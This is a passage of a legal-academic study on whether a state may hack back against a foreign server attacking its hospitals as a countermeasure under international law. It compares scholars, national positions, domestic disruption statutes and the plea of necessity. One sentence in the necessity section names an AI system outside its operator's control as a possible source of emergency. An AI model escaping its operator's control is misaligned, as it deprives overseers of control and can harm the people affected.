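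Michael Schmitt edited the Manual, so his understanding of Rule 21 deserves some weight, but his articles and the Manual are not independent authorities.

Later in the same article, Schmitt and Johnson say that a state's primary purpose in taking countermeasures must be either to end the unlawful operation or to secure reparation. Taken literally, this is the broad reading, which would let B disable the server mainly to save its patients. Yet they also consider a response unlawful if it is unlikely to lead the responsible state to desist or make reparation. The two positions are compatible only if A "desists" when B cuts off A's attack, and a strict reader denies that it does.

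### How scholars deal with "induce"

In his 2014 article, Schmitt writes that the only permissible purpose of countermeasures is "to return a situation to lawfulness", which B could arguably do alone by ending the attack. But he also defines countermeasures as acts meant to "compel or convince" the other state to desist, and elsewhere he describes their purpose as giving it an incentive to do so.

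In 1998 an activist group called the Electronic Disturbance Theater tried to overwhelm Pentagon systems with traffic, and the US military launched an operation against the group in return. Schmitt argues that whether this hack-back was a lawful countermeasure depends on whether the group violated international law and how its activities were connected to another state. In discussing this case, he does not ask what the Pentagon was trying to induce that state to do.

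In his article, Lahmann argues that a hack-back that violates sovereignty without amounting to force has to rely on the law of countermeasures. He lists proportionality, fundamental human rights, the ban on force and other peremptory rules as limits on operations meant "to halt or thwart" an attack. As in his book, he leaves out the condition that a countermeasure must aim to induce the wrongdoing state to comply. He says he is not going into detail, so the omission is weak evidence that he rejects the condition. He seems to assume that a hack-back will meet it.

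Deeks is more careful about the purpose. She examines Defend Forward, a US military strategy that aims to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source". She would allow the United States to present operations under it as countermeasures if they respond proportionately to breaches and are intended to prompt the wrongdoing state to stop. This is close to the mixed reading, but she does not explain how halting an operation at its source would prompt a state to do anything, and her main example avoids the problem.

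In that example, Russian military intelligence tampers with voter rolls in twenty North Carolina counties, so that 20,000 people cannot vote. The United States responds by temporarily disabling a server that handles the Russian foreign ministry's communications. Because the server had no part in the tampering, disabling it serves to pressure Russia to comply, which would be allowed even on a strict reading of the rule. Deeks therefore shows that a cyber countermeasure can be lawful, but does not show that a state may hack back to stop an operation directly.

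Of these writers, Tsagourias addresses the issue most directly. He accepts that Article 49 states a narrow purpose, but argues that countermeasures have always served other purposes too. He adopts a classification by the Italian scholar Enzo Cannizzaro that includes "executive" countermeasures, in which the injured state removes the effects of the breach and secures the benefits it was owed, "even without the cooperation of the wrongdoing State". B's shutdown fits this category well. Arangio-Ruiz had presented the same category to the commission in 1991.

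The argument has a weakness, because Cannizzaro's list also includes "retributive" countermeasures, which impose a cost on the wrongdoer, and Tsagourias endorses the classification without excluding them. If a purpose is lawful because states have long pursued it, some forms of punishment become lawful too, although the commission plainly meant to rule punishment out. A defender of hack-backs would need a reason to keep the executive function and drop the retributive one. A plausible reason is that stopping a breach gives the injured state only what it was already owed, whereas punishment adds something. But that is an argument about what the law should permit, and Article 49 still allows countermeasures only "in order to induce" compliance.

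Tsagourias would also judge a measure's proportionality partly by its purpose, so B could ask how much interference it needed to restore its hospitals. Schmitt keeps to the test in Article 51, so in his view a countermeasure can be excessive even if nothing milder would have made the other state stop.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked case from the NATO centre that supported the Manual, states a demanding version of the purpose test. A cyber countermeasure is lawful only if its object is "strictly limited to inducing" the other state to comply. B's hack-back would fail this test if B acted solely to protect its patients, and might fail even if its motives were mixed. The scenario concerns an attack on unrelated government servers, so it did not require applying the test to a protective shutdown. Paddeu's argument against substitute performance leads to the same result.

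Hack-backs are most useful while an attack is running, when the injured state has had the least time to find out who is behind it. Lahmann regards this as the main legal obstacle to hacking back. Schmitt, however, would excuse a "mistaken, but reasonable" belief about the attacker's identity. That conflicts with the commission's objective test and with his own statement that a response does not qualify as a countermeasure if the injured state's assessment turns out to be unfounded. A state that cannot identify the attacker in time may have to rely on necessity instead.

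The ability to hack back also has a drawback that other countermeasures, such as withholding a debt, lack. A state usually needs flaws in the target's software to get in, so it has a reason to keep the flaws it discovers secret instead of having them repaired, even if its own hospitals use the same software. Lahmann points out that this makes everyone's systems less secure, since criminals and other states may find the same flaws.

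### A series of short attacks

Suppose A's agency disrupts the hospitals for an hour, stops, and does it again two days later. B locates the server after the fifth attack, during a lull. If that attack is over and the next has not begun, disabling the server looks like an anticipatory countermeasure.

Schmitt would let B act. He excludes countermeasures against a wrongful act that is complete and unlikely to be repeated. But if the act is one in a series, and it is reasonable to conclude from the earlier attacks that more will follow, B may take countermeasures to make A give up its "pattern of conduct". Deeks adopts the same rule.

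It is less clear how this fits into the Articles. Article 15 covers a breach made up of several acts only if the acts are "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The commission had in mind wrongs such as apartheid, which consist of a pattern, whereas each attack on the hospitals is wrongful by itself. B could instead rely on Article 14, under which a continuing breach lasts as long as the unlawful conduct does. This works best if A's malware stays inside the hospital systems between attacks and A can still control it through the server, because the intrusion then continues even when the disruption pauses. Lahmann takes a similar view of necessity and would treat a danger as imminent for as long as the attacker can operate the malware remotely.

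If A leaves nothing behind and breaks in afresh each time, the argument that its attacks form a single breach is weaker. But A still owes reparation for the completed attacks and may owe assurances that it will not repeat them. If B is seeking to make A meet these obligations, it does not need to treat the series as one breach, because its countermeasure would respond to a breach that has already happened. Even someone who thinks countermeasures may only induce compliance could accept a shutdown for that purpose.

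Whether the attacks form one continuing breach or several separate ones matters most if B wants only protection and relies on the broad reading. B is ending the breach if it is continuing, but otherwise B is preventing a new one, which none of the three readings permits.

Whether the attacks count as one breach or several can also affect whether B must suspend its countermeasures when the dispute goes to court. If every pause counted as cessation, A could stop attacking when the case was filed, have the server restored and start again. Treating the series as one breach prevents this, although resuming the attacks would also be good evidence of A's bad faith.

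Tsagourias adds that B may measure the proportionality of a single response against the combined effect of the earlier operations. Five one-hour attacks can therefore justify a stronger response than any one of them could. The longer the intervals between operations, the harder it is to treat them as one pattern. Deeks imagines Russian interference in 2016 that continues through the 2018 elections, with more planned for 2020, and would allow the United States to respond. Because two years is a long pause, it would be safer for the United States to rely on the reparation and assurances that Russia still owes than to claim that the breach never stopped.

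### Criminals in a state that does nothing

In the other hard case, which is more common, criminals in A with no link to its government are running the attack on B's hospitals. B has asked A to stop them, and A could do so but ignores the request. The attack is not attributable to A, so A's only possible breach of international law is a failure to meet its duty of due diligence.

The classic statement of that duty comes from the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. Some governments doubt that it binds states in cyberspace. CCDCOE assumes that it does and treats A as in breach if all of these conditions are met:

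- The operation violates B's rights.
- It comes from A's territory or passes through it.
- It would have been unlawful if A had carried it out.
- It has serious consequences for B.
- A knows about it, or should know.
- A fails to take feasible measures to stop it.

A must try to stop the operation but doesn't have to succeed. It can't excuse inaction by citing its own law, such as a statute that bars officials from interfering with private computers. But B needs evidence that A knew of the operation, which may be hard to get when the attack runs through many countries. Schmitt mentions a North Korean operation in 2013 that used more than a thousand internet addresses in forty countries to shut down South Korean banks and broadcasters. Most of those countries probably had no part in it, and South Korea could not have taken countermeasures against them simply because the traffic came from their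 territory.

If A has breached its duty, B may take countermeasures against A, but it is less clear whether B may direct them at the criminals' server. Jensen explains that, under the Manual, countermeasures do not excuse an operation against private persons unless a state is responsible for their acts. Schmitt would let B interfere with private equipment as long as the object of the countermeasure is a state. In his example of a firm that attacks a foreign competitor, he would rule out countermeasures against the firm unless its acts were attributable to its home state or that state had wrongfully failed to control it. This suggests that B may act against the criminals' server when A is at fault for leaving it running.

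However, Schmitt also writes that B must design the countermeasure to compel A to police the computers and activities on its territory. If B disables the server itself, the attack stops, but A has made no effort to police its territory and may be no more willing to do so next time. Lahmann writes that a breach of due diligence is "arguably" enough to justify hacking back at the source, but he does not address this problem.

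Someone who thinks countermeasures may only induce compliance has a stronger objection here than in the original hospital case. When A's own agency ran the attack, the shutdown at least deprived A of something useful and gave it a reason to reconsider. The criminals' server is worth nothing to A's government, which might even welcome its removal. B could instead withhold the $50 million or block government websites until A acts against the criminals.

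In CCDCOE's scenario, the injured state, B, appears to choose pressure of this kind. A cyber operation from state A's territory causes an aircraft crash in B that kills many people. B asks A to shut down the control servers immediately and gets no answer. A week later, someone floods hundreds of A's government servers with traffic, and the analysis assumes that B is responsible. People in A lose access to electronic prescriptions, tax filing and public transport tickets. The scenario describes no action against the control servers.

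CCDCOE considers the flooding potentially lawful, but less proportionate because it affected unrelated services. Shutting down the control servers might have protected the next aircraft with much less harm to people in A. But under CCDCOE's test, B would have to show that it shut them down strictly to induce A to comply.

The mixed reading allows B to disable the criminals' server if B is also trying to make A enforce the law. B would need some evidence of this, such as repeated requests or an offer to share what it knows about the criminals. It could also tell A that it will keep acting against servers on A's territory until A's own police do so. The intrusion then puts pressure on A, since few governments want a foreign agency operating in their country's networks, and A can end it by doing its duty. If A is indifferent to the intrusion on its sovereignty, or prefers to let B do the work,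 B's claim to be inducing compliance becomes weak.

The broad reading makes the shutdown easier for B to justify, but B has to extend it slightly. In the original case, B ended A's breach by ending A's attack. Here the criminals cause the harm and A's breach is its failure to act, so B has to argue that it may end the harm A should have tried to prevent. That is reasonable where one order from A to a hosting company would have stopped the attack, because B gets no more than A's compliance would have given it. But if a reasonable effort by A would have failed, B gets a result that A did not owe it.

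Proportionality is not a strong objection to the shutdown. Schmitt would measure the response against A's failure to police its territory, not only against the damage the criminals caused. CCDCOE gives more weight to the risk of further deaths. Disabling one server that serves only criminals should be proportionate under either approach. Broad pressure on A's public services is much harder to justify, especially if A was only slow to act.

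The right to take countermeasures may also end before the attack does. Once A starts to make a reasonable effort, it is no longer breaching its duty, even if the criminals are still at work. B may then continue countermeasures only to obtain reparation for A's earlier failure, so it can no longer justify disabling the server as a way of ending A's breach. If A had made a reasonable effort from the beginning, B would have no right to take countermeasures against A under any of the three readings, even though B's patients would be in just as much danger.

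## What governments say and what their laws permit

The Articles on State Responsibility bind states only as far as they reflect custom, so what governments do and say also affects what a countermeasure may be used for. If enough governments shut down attacking servers abroad and openly defended this as a countermeasure, a state under attack could rely on their practice, even if the drafters of the 2001 Articles meant countermeasures only to pressure the wrongdoing state into complying. Many governments have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, and a few have given their agencies the power to disrupt computers in other countries. But the published views seldom deal with real operations, and the laws seldom cite a basis in international law.

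### How national positions describe the purpose

When South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) announced the country's position, it said that 32 countries had published one as of June 2025. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released theirs in July, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Even close allies differ in how much they have said. ComplexDiscovery reports that by early 2026, 17 NATO members had their own positions, ten more had only a joint EU declaration of November 2024, and five, including Turkey, had neither.

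The Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database that CCDCOE helps maintain, collects governments' statements on a page called *Countermeasures*. The table sorts these statements by how they describe the purpose of a countermeasure. It also includes two newer documents, *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* and *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, each issued in 2025 by the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

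| Purpose of countermeasures | Governments |
|---|---|
| To induce, compel or persuade the responsible state to comply | Austria (2024), Canada (2022), Costa Rica (2023), Czech Republic (2024), Estonia (2021), Germany (2021), Ireland (2023), Japan (2021), New Zealand (2020), Poland (2022), Romania (2021), Thailand (2025), United Kingdom (2018, 2021), United States (2016, 2021) |
| To stop the breach, or to secure, procure or ensure cessation, reparation or compliance | Australia (2020), Colombia (2025), Denmark (2023), Finland (2020), Italy (2021), Sweden (2022), United Kingdom (2022) |
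| Mentions action against the attacking systems, or protection as an aim | France (2019), Netherlands (2019), Norway (2021), Switzerland (2021) |
| No purpose stated | Israel (2020), Russia (2021), Singapore (2021) |
| Doubts or opposes countermeasures in cyberspace | Brazil (2020, 2021), China (2017), Cuba (2017) |

The fourteen governments in the first row mostly repeat Article 49, so their statements are as ambiguous as the article. Canada, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic contrast inducing compliance with retaliation or punishment, as the commission did. None of the fourteen says whether an injured state may itself end an attack.

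Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the most restrictive wording. It wants countermeasures to be "aimed solely at inducing compliance, not punishment", and used only as a last resort after peaceful efforts have failed. Taken literally, "solely" would rule out even the mixed reading, because B also wants to save its patients when it disables A's server. But Thailand, too, was contrasting inducement with punishment, and it may not have considered a measure that both protects the injured state and presses the wrongdoer to comply.

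In both its 2016 and 2021 statements, the United States requires a countermeasure to be "designed to" make the other state comply. This wording fits a test of the measure's design better than a test of motive, and B could try to meet that test by offering to restore the server. Under the United Kingdom's 2021 statement, a measure must aim to induce compliance and must also be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. A British lawyer would therefore have to explain why disabling this particular server would influence A.

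The looser wording in the second row is weak evidence that these governments accept direct action. Colombia's main text allows countermeasures "to ensure the cessation or reparation" of the unlawful conduct, but a footnote refers to procuring both "from the responsible State", which suggests that the responsible state has to supply them. Denmark also uses "procure" and requires an intention to compel the offending state to change its behaviour. The same paragraph limits countermeasures to what is necessary to end the illegal conduct, which would otherwise sound like permission for the injured state to end it.

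The United Kingdom appears in both rows because its government spoke of inducing compliance in 2021, and its attorney general said in 2022 that countermeasures serve "to stop the offending behaviour and ensure reparation". She did not present her wording as a change of position. If one government can switch between these verbs without noticing a difference, we learn little about what governments would let B do by counting how many use each verb.

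### Four governments that go further

In a July 2019 letter to parliament, the Dutch government gave the example of a state using a cyber operation to "shut down networks or systems that another state is using for a cyberattack". This is almost identical to the shutdown of A's server, and the government treated it as an ordinary countermeasure.

The letter also lists the conditions for countermeasures, including attribution, proportionality and the ban on force, but does not mention an aim of inducing compliance. This makes it the best support for the broad reading among the national positions, though the omission may mean little because the letter is a summary. The letter does require the injured state to invoke the other state's responsibility, which normally means demanding that it stop and make reparation. A state that has done so will usually be seeking compliance too, so the Dutch example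 also fits the mixed reading.

Norway says that a state may take countermeasures only to induce another state to stop a wrongful act or resume compliance. As an example of a countermeasure, it gives an operation to "disrupt the capability of the aggressor State" while that state is interfering in an election. Norway accepts that the operation would otherwise violate the aggressor's sovereignty, so it is using the law of countermeasures to excuse the operation. It does not explain how disruption would induce the aggressor to comply, but it evidently sees no conflict between disrupting and inducing.

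Switzerland comes closest to explaining how a measure that halts harm can also induce compliance. In its 2021 position, Switzerland requires a countermeasure to impose a legal disadvantage that aims to prompt the other state to stop its wrongful conduct or make reparation. From this, it concludes that it may be permissible, depending on the circumstances, to "block the computer system abroad originally used to commit the incident". It adds that a state may also act against other systems. On this view, B's shutdown can pressure A even though it also stops the attack. This is the clearest government support for the mixed reading, but it does not support the broad reading, because the disadvantage must still aim to change A's conduct.

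France's defence ministry wrote in 2019 that countermeasures are designed to "protect its interests and ensure they are respected" and to induce the responsible state to comply. France holds the mixed reading if a measure must serve both aims, and the broad reading if either is enough. The "and" favours the mixed reading, but a few lines later the ministry describes the "sole purpose" of countermeasures as ending the initial violation. The ministry says this to explain why countermeasures are peaceful, and it doesn't specify who has to end the violation.

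Some governments' statements about urgency also hint that countermeasures may directly halt harm. Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland say an injured state may act without warning when it must do so to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. A countermeasure that prevents damage within hours is more likely to be a shutdown than a trade restriction. But an urgent asset freeze can also prevent damage if it makes the wrongdoer stop sooner, so these exceptions are compatible with the strict reading, under which countermeasures may only induce compliance.

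### Governments that doubt the whole idea

Brazil has given the fullest reasons for caution. In 2021 it questioned whether the commission's rules on countermeasures reflect custom, and called for more discussion of whether countermeasures are lawful, in cyberspace and elsewhere. It argued that states differ in their ability to trace an attack, that attackers can make an innocent state look guilty, and that the speed of events could lead to escalation. These doubts continue objections it raised at the UN in 1992.

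China's and Cuba's statements are older and less specific. In 2017 China urged states to avoid introducing "force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace". That year, Cuba objected to a passage in a draft UN report that it thought would legitimise unilateral punitive action, including sanctions, by states claiming to be victims. The group of experts drafting the report failed to agree.

More recent evidence shows that all three remain cautious about the existing rules, but not that they have repeated these objections. In *International law*, a chapter on the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) place China and Cuba, along with Russia, Iran and Pakistan, among the states that wanted new binding rules for cyberspace. Brazil took a middle position, arguing that applying existing law was compatible with negotiating new rules. In 2024, the Chinese members of the expert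 group behind Chen and colleagues accepted that the right to take countermeasures is well established in general. Their position is milder than China's 2017 statement, but they did not speak for their government.

China's doubts about countermeasures in cyberspace matter more for B because of how China views sovereignty. Yamaguchi (2025), in *The Introduction of "Active Cyber Defence" and Its Assessment under International Law*, a study for Japan's defence research institute, notes that China counts unauthorised penetration of another state's networks as a possible violation of sovereignty. On that view, B needs an excuse for entering A's server even if it damages nothing. If countermeasures are not available in cyberspace, B loses the most obvious excuse.

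### Swiss, German and American powers to disrupt

Switzerland's legislation is broader than its legal position. Article 37 of its Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, lets the intelligence service enter computers abroad that are used to attack critical infrastructure in Switzerland, in order to disrupt, prevent or slow access to information. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, must agree. The article does not require that a state be behind the attack, and it does not mention countermeasures or any other ground in international law.

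Switzerland's 2021 position can fill that gap when a foreign state is responsible. If criminals carry out the attack and their host state has done what it reasonably can, Switzerland cannot take countermeasures, although Article 37 still allows the intelligence service to act under Swiss law. The statute therefore shows that Switzerland wants to be able to stop attacks at their source, but not that it regards every such operation as a countermeasure.

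Germany's five-stage model was a plan and not a statute. The coalition that later took office, in 2021, rejected hack-backs in principle, but the one formed in 2025 promised to expand active cyber defence within constitutional limits.

The German government's legal position offers two grounds for such operations, countermeasures and necessity. Germany accepts countermeasures on the terms of Article 49 but warns that cyber countermeasures easily cause unwanted side effects. It also allows a state to explore a foreign network to prepare a countermeasure and assess those side effects, if the exploration itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. Yamaguchi notes that where countermeasures and self-defence are unavailable, Germany would in limited circumstances permit active measures against a malicious operation on the ground of necessity. So if Germany shut down a foreign server, an observer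 could not tell from the act alone which ground it was relying on.

The American policy of "defend forward", which the Pentagon adopted in 2018, is the most openly aimed at stopping operations at their source. But it is weak evidence that countermeasures may halt harm directly, because the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, largely ruled them out as the policy's legal basis in a speech to military cyber lawyers in March 2020. He said the Defense Department often cannot tell, in the time it has to respond, whether an activity is unlawful and attributable to a state. In those circumstances, which the department believes are common, "countermeasures would not be available".

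Ney relied mainly on a different argument, that state practice was too thin to show that customary law generally prohibits operations in foreign networks without consent when they involve neither force nor unlawful intervention. If he is right, the United States often needs no legal excuse to disrupt a foreign server, and operations that need no excuse are not evidence of how far countermeasures may go.

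The press reported one such operation in February 2019, as Yamaguchi recounts. According to these reports, US Cyber Command took offline the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread disinformation on social media, during voting and vote counting in the 2018 midterm elections. The operation closely resembles Norway's example of disrupting a state that interferes in an election. But the reports relied on people familiar with the operation, and they cannot replace an official statement of why it was lawful.

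The American authorities have been far more open about disruption at home. The Chinese-linked hacking group Volt Typhoon had used infected routers to hide its traffic. To remove the malware, the FBI identified infected devices around the world, then selected only those in the United States. It tested its commands on the affected models to avoid damaging other files, acted under a court warrant, and made the operation public afterwards. Because the FBI stayed on American territory, the operation raised no question of foreign sovereignty, so the best-known case offers little evidence about countermeasures.

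### Japan's law of 2025

Japan discussed the basis in international law more openly than the other three countries before it created its power to enter and neutralise attackers' servers. In May 2025 it passed legislation that lets the authorities act against threats before they cause significant damage, according to The Record's *Japan enacts new Active Cyberdefense Law allowing for offensive cyber operations*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, expected the power to be operational within a year and a half.

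The police may use this power when a cyberattack, or a suspected one, threatens serious harm to life, health or property and the need is urgent. They can order the administrator of the equipment to remove the malicious program, or remove it themselves. The prime minister can also send in the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to work with the police when especially organised and planned attacks from abroad threaten important systems. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand, but reviews it afterwards if there was no time to get approval. For equipment abroad, the authorities must also consult the foreign minister, and the commission takes the result of that consultation into account.

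The Japanese government's expert panel considered the basis for operations under international law in *Recommendations for Improving Response Capabilities in the Field of Cybersecurity* (November 2024). It thought that some operations might break no international rule. For the rest, it named countermeasures and necessity as possible excuses and found necessity easier to invoke in practice. To rely on countermeasures, Japan would have to prove that the other state had already broken the law and that the response was proportionate to the damage.

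Japan has kept both countermeasures and necessity available as legal grounds, although its panel leaned towards necessity. The panel only advised the government, and Masaaki Taira, the minister responsible for cyber security, told parliament more generally that international law permits such operations in certain circumstances. In its 2021 position, Japan had already accepted that states may invoke necessity when they meet the commission's conditions. The same document describes countermeasures as a way to induce the responsible state to stop and make reparation.

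The preference makes sense because Japan expects to act before an attack begins. The government gave the example of malware that has infected household devices and stays in contact with a control server but has not yet been activated, so the attacker could strike at any moment. *Access and Neutralisation Measures and International Law* (Sakai 2024), a set of slides that a law professor presented to the panel, describes the planned operations as preventive. But a countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already occurred. Yamaguchi suggests that planting the malware might itself be a breach, or that Japan might rely on an earlier breach that the same state has not yet repaired. Either argument requires Japan to know which state is responsible.

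Japan's legislation also has a protective purpose. The police act because leaving the server alone would endanger people, and the conditions for using the power don't require them to seek a change in another government's conduct. If Japan defended such an operation as a countermeasure, protection would be a sufficient aim only on the broad reading. On the mixed reading, Japan would also have to be pressing the responsible state to comply, for example through a diplomatic demand. A plea of necessity wouldn't raise this difficulty because it doesn't require an aim of inducing compliance.

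The panel did not give that as its reason, however. It was worried about proportionality and about proving a breach. Its explanation of countermeasures is also rather loose about their purpose, describing them as measures by which an injured state seeks to have the wrongful act stopped and its losses made good, without using the word "induce". A strict reader therefore cannot cite the panel as having found that direct action falls outside the law of countermeasures.

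### Secret operations and unstated grounds

In its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, the International Law Commission took the view that confidential conduct cannot contribute to custom unless it is revealed, because governments can hardly accept or reject a practice they don't know about. This excludes most hack-backs, whatever the governments behind them privately believe. Because Japan hopes that its conduct will shape the law, Yamaguchi recommends that it publish its reasons, aims and legal assessment when it acts against a foreign state's organs, even if it has to keep the technical details secret.

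If a government reveals an operation but not its legal assessment, its legal position remains unclear. A state that admits disabling a server abroad but says nothing more may have thought that it was taking a countermeasure, that necessity excused it, or that it had not broken any rule. The last possibility is realistic because governments disagree about when entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty. Germany and Canada do not count operations with negligible effects as violations, whereas the African Union's common position counts any unauthorised access by a state, however slight the effect. *Criteria for Assessing Violations of Sovereignty by Cross-Border Cyber Operations*, a later article by Yamaguchi, traces disagreements over active cyber defence to this split.

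Domestic laws are also poor evidence that states regard stopping attacks abroad as a lawful countermeasure. Statutes that authorise agencies to disrupt foreign servers show that some states are prepared to act without waiting for the host state, and other governments can read these statutes and object. But the Swiss law names no basis in international law, Japan's panel preferred necessity as the justification, and the Pentagon's chief lawyer said that countermeasures would often be unavailable.

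The national positions are better evidence of what governments accept as law, because they are public and discuss countermeasures by name. South Korea's foreign ministry treats the accumulation of such papers as state practice, but Thailand describes its own as legal interpretation that creates no new obligations. The positions' main weakness is that they are general. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, finds that those published by July 2025 mostly confirm that broad areas of law apply and leave open how they apply to particular situations.

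A defender of direct action could also cite other governments' silence about the Dutch example. It has been public since 2019, and none of the other positions in the toolkit's collection contains an objection to it. HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States* reports the handbook's warning that silence can sometimes count as acquiescence. But silence matters mainly when the circumstances call for a response, and a one-sentence illustration in a letter to the Dutch parliament did not obviously require one.

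Governments have debated whether uninjured states may help with countermeasures more fully than whether countermeasures may directly halt harm. Estonia openly argued in 2019 that uninjured states may help. According to Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, ten other states had taken a position by February 2025, and six of the eleven clearly supported some form of such help. He also finds that several statements confuse different kinds of countermeasure. In the published positions, no government has argued that "induce" includes ending an attack oneself and asked others to agree or disagree.

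On this evidence, Norway and Switzerland support the mixed reading, and France probably does. Only the Dutch omission and one possible interpretation of the French text support the broad reading. Most other governments use words that fit both readings. This is too little evidence to establish a general practice accepted as law, especially while states such as Brazil and China doubt that countermeasures belong in cyberspace at all. B can still use the Norwegian and Swiss statements to show that "induce" can include a shutdown that also presses A to comply.

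The strength of that argument depends partly on which state A is. If B shut down a Dutch server being used to attack B's hospitals, the Netherlands could hardly object that this was the wrong kind of countermeasure, because the Dutch government has described that response as available. Brazil could raise the objection without contradicting anything it has said.

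## Necessity and self-defence as other grounds for stopping harm

If the strict reading is right, B may not disable A's server as a countermeasure just to stop the attack on B's hospitals. Defenders of that reading can answer that B has other legal grounds, necessity and self-defence, which both let a state deal with a danger directly, whatever the other state decides. But each has demanding conditions, so the strength of this answer depends on how much harm B must endure when those conditions aren't met.

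### The conditions of necessity

Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, necessity excuses a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. B does not have to be inducing anyone to act, so it can plead necessity even if it does not care what A does next. However, the threshold is high. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, points out that Article 25 is worded as a prohibition with exceptions, and that the commission expected necessity to be available only rarely.

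Keeping B's hospitals working should count as an essential interest. The commission declined to list essential interests because they depend on the circumstances. But in 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States all classed healthcare as critical infrastructure, and Germany regards protecting citizens from serious physical harm as essential in any case. B cannot make an interest essential just by calling it critical. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) treats the test as objective. A port, for example, may be essential to a country that imports its food by sea but not to one that imports it overland.

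The Tallinn Manual treats a peril as grave if it would destroy the interest or leave it largely dysfunctional. An attack that shuts down hospitals meets that standard, but one that slows their booking systems probably does not. Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that necessity can apply to an attack already under way, because a state can still prevent further harm. The commission wrote that in cases of necessity the peril will not yet have occurred, but they do not read this as excluding ongoing attacks.

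The peril must also be imminent, though it need not be close in time. In the Danube case, Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning its share of the dams. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. The Tallinn experts would let a state act when its last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass. Their test would help B between two attacks, when B could not use a countermeasure merely to prevent the next one.

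Schaller objects that this test makes it easy to justify acting early against a harm that is still far off, and he doubts that it reflects customary law. Investigators who find unfamiliar code in a network may be unable to tell whether someone put it there to spy or to prepare a destructive attack.

Lahmann suggests that most pleas of necessity fail because the state had some other way to deal with the situation. The court noted that Hungary could have protected Budapest's drinking water by treating the river water, and that the higher cost did not matter. B would likewise have to try purely defensive measures first, such as disconnecting the infected systems and restoring them from backups. Most of the Tallinn experts thought B would have to accept a tool to unlock the hospitals' records if another government offered one. A minority would have considered only B's own capabilities.

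When A is the attacker, B must also explain why it cannot simply withhold the $50 million, which is lawful on every reading. B's best answer is that A might take weeks to give in and the patients cannot wait. But B does not have to be certain that disabling the server will work. Arimatsu and Schmitt would ask what a reasonable state would do in the same circumstances, and require B to choose the least harmful of the options about equally likely to succeed.

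Even then, B may not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it breaches, or of the international community as a whole. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the affected state as "less imperilled", which suggests a comparison between the two states' interests. Arimatsu and Schmitt see a fixed limit as well. In their view, B may not cripple A's power grid, for example, even if B faces a far greater danger. A has no essential interest in running its attack, but it may have one in the server's other functions.

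Schaller finds little state practice to support this condition. In several of the older disputes that the commission cited, governments argued about necessity without weighing the other side's interests. The American scholar Robert Sloane traces the weighing of interests to national criminal law. If the condition is not part of customary law, states can plead necessity more easily, which increases the danger to everyone else.

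B also loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the emergency. The court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any event, because it had helped bring the situation about. The Tallinn experts did not think a state would lose the plea merely by failing to protect its own systems. B's plea would be weaker if its intelligence service had known of the flaw A exploited and kept it secret for use in hack-backs.

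Schaller and Lahmann both hold that necessity can never excuse the use of force, but the Tallinn experts could not agree on this. B can therefore plead necessity with more confidence for switching off a server than for physically destroying it.

### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

The textbook example of necessity involved no wrongdoing state. On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian supertanker carrying more than 100,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After several attempts to contain the spill failed, Britain sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the oil still on board. Britain acted directly against the danger, as B would by disabling the server, and was not trying to make Liberia or the ship's owner do anything.

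The bombing is an imperfect precedent because Britain never gave a legal justification for it. The government only described the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else. Schaller reports that neither the owner nor any government protested, while Lahmann mentions legal controversy and discomfort among states. Even if nobody protested, Britain had made no legal claim for other governments to accept or reject.

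The facts were also easier than B's because the wreck lay outside any state's territory and nobody could move the danger elsewhere in response. A server on A's territory may have other users, and its operator may restart the attack from another machine or retaliate. The use of bombs further weakens the example if necessity cannot excuse force, although bombing a stranded private tanker at sea is hard to compare with an attack on another state.

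### Acting before the attacker is known

Necessity does not require a wrongdoer. A storm, an industrial accident or an AI system outside its operator's control could create the same kind of emergency as an attack. B can therefore plead necessity before it knows who is behind the attack. Lahmann considers this the main attraction of necessity for states that want to hack back, since reliable attribution takes time. B's analysts might find the controlling server within hours but need weeks to connect it to a government.

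A state that misidentifies the attacker can still rely on necessity, though it could not justify its act as a countermeasure. It might lose the plea of necessity if it disabled the wrong server, because disabling a machine that had no part in the attack protected nobody. The commission accepted some uncertainty about the future as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the peril. It is doubtful whether this would cover an error about which machine was causing the harm.

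Necessity can also apply when no state has broken the law. Arimatsu and Schmitt imagine hackers operating from a state that cannot stop them. That state has not breached its duty of due diligence, so the victim cannot take countermeasures against it, but the victim may still act against the hackers if the other conditions for necessity are met. But if the host state is able and willing to stop the attack, the victim has to let it do so.

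When B disables A's server, it may also disrupt communications in a third state. A valid countermeasure against A does not excuse a breach of B's obligations to that state, but Schaller suggests that necessity might.

### The risk of routine emergencies

Lahmann worries about how easily states can act without attribution under necessity. Necessity suspends the ordinary rules for unforeseen emergencies, but serious cyberattacks keep happening, and the technology makes them hard to attribute quickly. He argues that if states plead necessity every time, the exception will gradually become the rule and the law will become less predictable. He accepts that a state could sometimes succeed with the plea, but he does not want governments to make it the default legal basis for hack-backs. Japan's expert panel later moved towards that default when it found necessity easier to invoke than countermeasures.

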